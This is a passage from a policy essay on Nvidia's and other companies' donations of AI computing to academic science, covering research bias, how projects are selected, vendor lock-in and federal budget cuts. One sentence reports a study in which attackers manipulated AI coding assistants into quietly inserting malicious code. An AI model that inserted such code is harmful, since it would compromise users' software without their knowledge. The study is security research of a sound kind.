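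Now that GPUs dominate, ideas that don't suit them have the same trouble. A network in which 90% of the weights are zero should need only a tenth of the multiplications, but GPUs save little time when the zeros are scattered at random, because they process numbers in regular blocks. Since 2020 Nvidia's data centre GPUs have had a shortcut for one regular pattern, in which two of every four weights are zero. A researcher with free access to those GPUs has a good reason to study that pattern, whether or not it is the best one.

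The bias also affects fields outside computer science. A chemist with a free GPU allocation may train a model on old measurements instead of paying for new ones. This could add to the crowding that the *Nature* study found in topics with plenty of data.

More donors would help less than one might expect, because AMD's GPUs work much like Nvidia's and Google's chips are even more specialised for neural-network arithmetic. Public laboratories can do more. Argonne, for example, runs a test facility with unusual AI chips from smaller companies such as Cerebras, and DOE offered the facility to NAIRR researchers.

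Hooker's argument has limits, too. Many scientific problems do suit GPUs, and researchers who use similar machines can easily share code and repeat each other's work. A gift of GPUs does harm only if it draws people away from better ideas. That depends on how much other funding researchers can get, so the best protection is probably plenty of ordinary grants.

### Who chooses the projects?

Evidence from medicine suggests that company money affects which questions scientists ask. In 2018 Alice Fabbri and colleagues reviewed 36 studies on this and concluded that industry funding can steer research towards products companies can sell and away from the questions that matter most for public health. This can happen without anyone falsifying results. If a company pays for ten studies of a drug and nobody pays for a study of exercise, doctors learn much more about the drug.

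Nvidia earns money whether its GPUs simulate a virus or a battery, so it has little reason to prefer one disease or material over another. But it does have a reason to prefer projects that need many GPUs, and perhaps to avoid research into how to do without them.

The best safeguard is for someone other than the donors to choose which projects get resources. NSF awarded NAIRR resources through a competition, according to *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*. In one project NSF now advertises, researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette showed that attackers could manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting malicious code while everything looked normal. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all contributed to the pilot and offer such assistants, so the donors evidently did not keep out research that could embarrass them.

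DOE also selects the Genesis Mission projects itself, although large teams need a company before they can apply. Allen and Taufer point out that the deadline for small projects came only about six weeks after DOE opened its call. Universities that already had industrial partners and staff to write proposals could meet it much more easily than a small college.

The parts of Nvidia's pledge outside the Genesis Mission have no such safeguard yet. If Nvidia picks the universities and projects itself, it will have more influence over them than it had in the NAIRR pilot. It could avoid most of that influence by giving the computing time to NSF and letting NSF's reviewers distribute it.

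### Relying on one supplier

University researchers depended on Nvidia long before the pledge. The ten most common types of GPU in the papers that Hao, Huang and colleagues examined were all Nvidia's. Moving programs written in CUDA to other chips takes work, so a gift of more Nvidia computing will tend to reinforce that dependence.

The more immediate problem comes when the gift ends. A group that relies on 32 free GPUs would have to pay about $70,000 a month to rent them at $3 an hour each. Most academics have no cloud budget, so many would have to abandon the work or ask for another donation. A professor in that position may hesitate to criticise the donor.

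NAIRR has a similar weakness on a national scale. The San Diego Supercomputer Center (2026) announced that NSF had awarded $35 million over five years for a permanent operations centre. But GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* notes that this money can't pay for research or new computers. The centre will coordinate machines that others provide. If companies lost interest, NAIRR would have to rely on public supercomputers. One of the most important of these, the new Horizon machine in Texas, also uses Nvidia's GPUs.

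Having several donors helps more here than with the hardware lottery. AMD's $500 million gives some groups a chance to adapt their programs to a second company's chips, which DOE's newest working supercomputer, Lux, already uses. Agencies could also make portability a condition of their awards, for example by asking teams to show that new software runs on at least two companies' chips.

Open models are another good answer, because they outlast the gift. Credits expire, but anyone can keep a copy of Walrus and run it on their own computer. The same should be true of the models that the Allen Institute for AI is building with money and equipment from NSF and Nvidia. MeriTalk reported that these would first be used to discover materials and improve predictions of what proteins do. A university with four GPUs can't train a model like that, but it may well be able to adapt one.

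### Can company money replace public money?

The administration has twice asked Congress for deep cuts to the agencies that fund most academic science. The table shows, in billions of dollars, its requests for NSF, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and DOE's Office of Science, and what Congress enacted for fiscal 2026.

| Agency | 2026 request | 2026 enacted | 2027 request | Cut sought for 2027 |
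|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | 3.9 | 8.75 | 3.96 | 54.7% |
| NIH | 28.4 | 47.2 | 41.2 | 12.8% |
| DOE Office of Science | 7.1 | 8.4 | 7.14 | 15% |

The NSF and DOE figures come from the American Geophysical Union's *FY27 President's Budget Request, Largely A Repeat* (2026). The NIH figures come from Harvard's *Congress Moves to Finalize FY26 Appropriations* (2026) and FABBS's *President's FY27 Budget Request Slashes Funding for Federal Science Agencies, Again* (2026), and the percentages from Harvard's *President Trump Releases FY27 Budget Request* (2026). Some reports give a 13% cut for the Office of Science, apparently because they compare the request with the 2025 budget.

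Congress largely rejected the first set of cuts. For 2026 it reduced NSF's budget by 3.4%, raised the Office of Science's by 1.9% and left NIH's almost level, according to *Multiple science agencies escape Trump's proposed cuts* (Zhang, 2026). It also barred NSF from cutting any research directorate to more than 5% below its 2024 level. The engineering society ASME called the outcome a "significant win" in *Congress Finalizes Most FY 2026 Appropriations*.

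Scientific societies were much less happy in April, when the administration again asked for similar cuts. The American Geophysical Union, which represents Earth and space scientists, called them "devastating" and warned that Congress might not reject them this time, with an election coming and a $200 billion request for the war in Iran. Leigh Stearns, a glaciologist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Scientific American, "We cannot cut the pipeline and expect the output to continue."

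So far Congress seems unlikely to cut science funding nearly as much as the administration wants. The House would cut NSF by 20%, to $7 billion, but give the Office of Science $8.53 billion, slightly more than this year, according to the newsletter *Appropriations Update*. In November the Senate's Republican-led appropriations committee proposed $8.8 billion for NSF, a small increase, as McKenzie (2026) reported in *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*. The two chambers have to agree by 11 December, when temporary funding runs out, or extend it again.

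Even after Congress passes a budget, agencies may award fewer grants than usual. *Science Policy News from AIP* (2026), published in APS News, reported that NIH had made about 10,000 awards by spring 2026, compared with around 18,000 at the same point in earlier years, and that the money awarded had fallen by a similar proportion. NIH's director promised to speed up and spend the full budget by the end of September, but the number of grants can fall even if an agency spends everything. Paying for a five-year grant of $500,000 a year up front uses $2.5 million of this year's budget instead of $500,000, which leaves less for other applicants.

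Company pledges are far too small to make up for cuts as large as those in the 2027 request. The three cuts together would come to about $12 billion a year. Nvidia's $200 million a year would cover less than 2% of that. If all eleven companies spread their $2.4 billion over five years, as Nvidia plans to, they would cover 4%. The House's cut to NSF alone, $1.75 billion, is almost nine times Nvidia's yearly amount.

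Politicians can use a headline about $6 billion for science to make cuts look smaller than they are, and few people will check how much of it is computing time from companies. But there is no evidence that the pledge caused any of the proposed cuts, which the administration announced six months earlier. The administration also doesn't seem to have argued that company gifts make federal grants unnecessary.

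Private funding also tends to produce different research. In a 2023 study, Tania Babina and colleagues examined what researchers at 22 American universities did after federal funding for their fields fell sharply. Companies replaced some of the lost money, but the researchers published less, started fewer high-tech companies, and filed more patents, which private firms were more likely to own. Company money seems to have kept some of the work going but left less of it openly available.

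DOE's budget request suggests that AI could displace other science within the government too. *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the request includes $1.2 billion for quantum computing and for operating costs and laboratory upgrades tied to three AI supercomputers, Lux, Equinox and Solstice. That money would come from funds Congress had set aside for hydrogen projects. Biological and environmental research would lose 54% of its funding, and even mathematics and computing research would lose some. So the public can still have to spend a lot on a supercomputer when companies provide much of the hardware.

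In the request, DOE proposes closing its Atmospheric Radiation Measurement facility, which would be bad for AI itself. The facility's instruments have recorded clouds, aerosols and sunlight since the early 1990s. Scientists use measurements like these to train and test weather and climate models, including those that run on GPUs, and donated computing can't recreate observations that nobody made. AlphaFold also depended on public data. It learned from protein structures that researchers had spent decades measuring, largely with government money.
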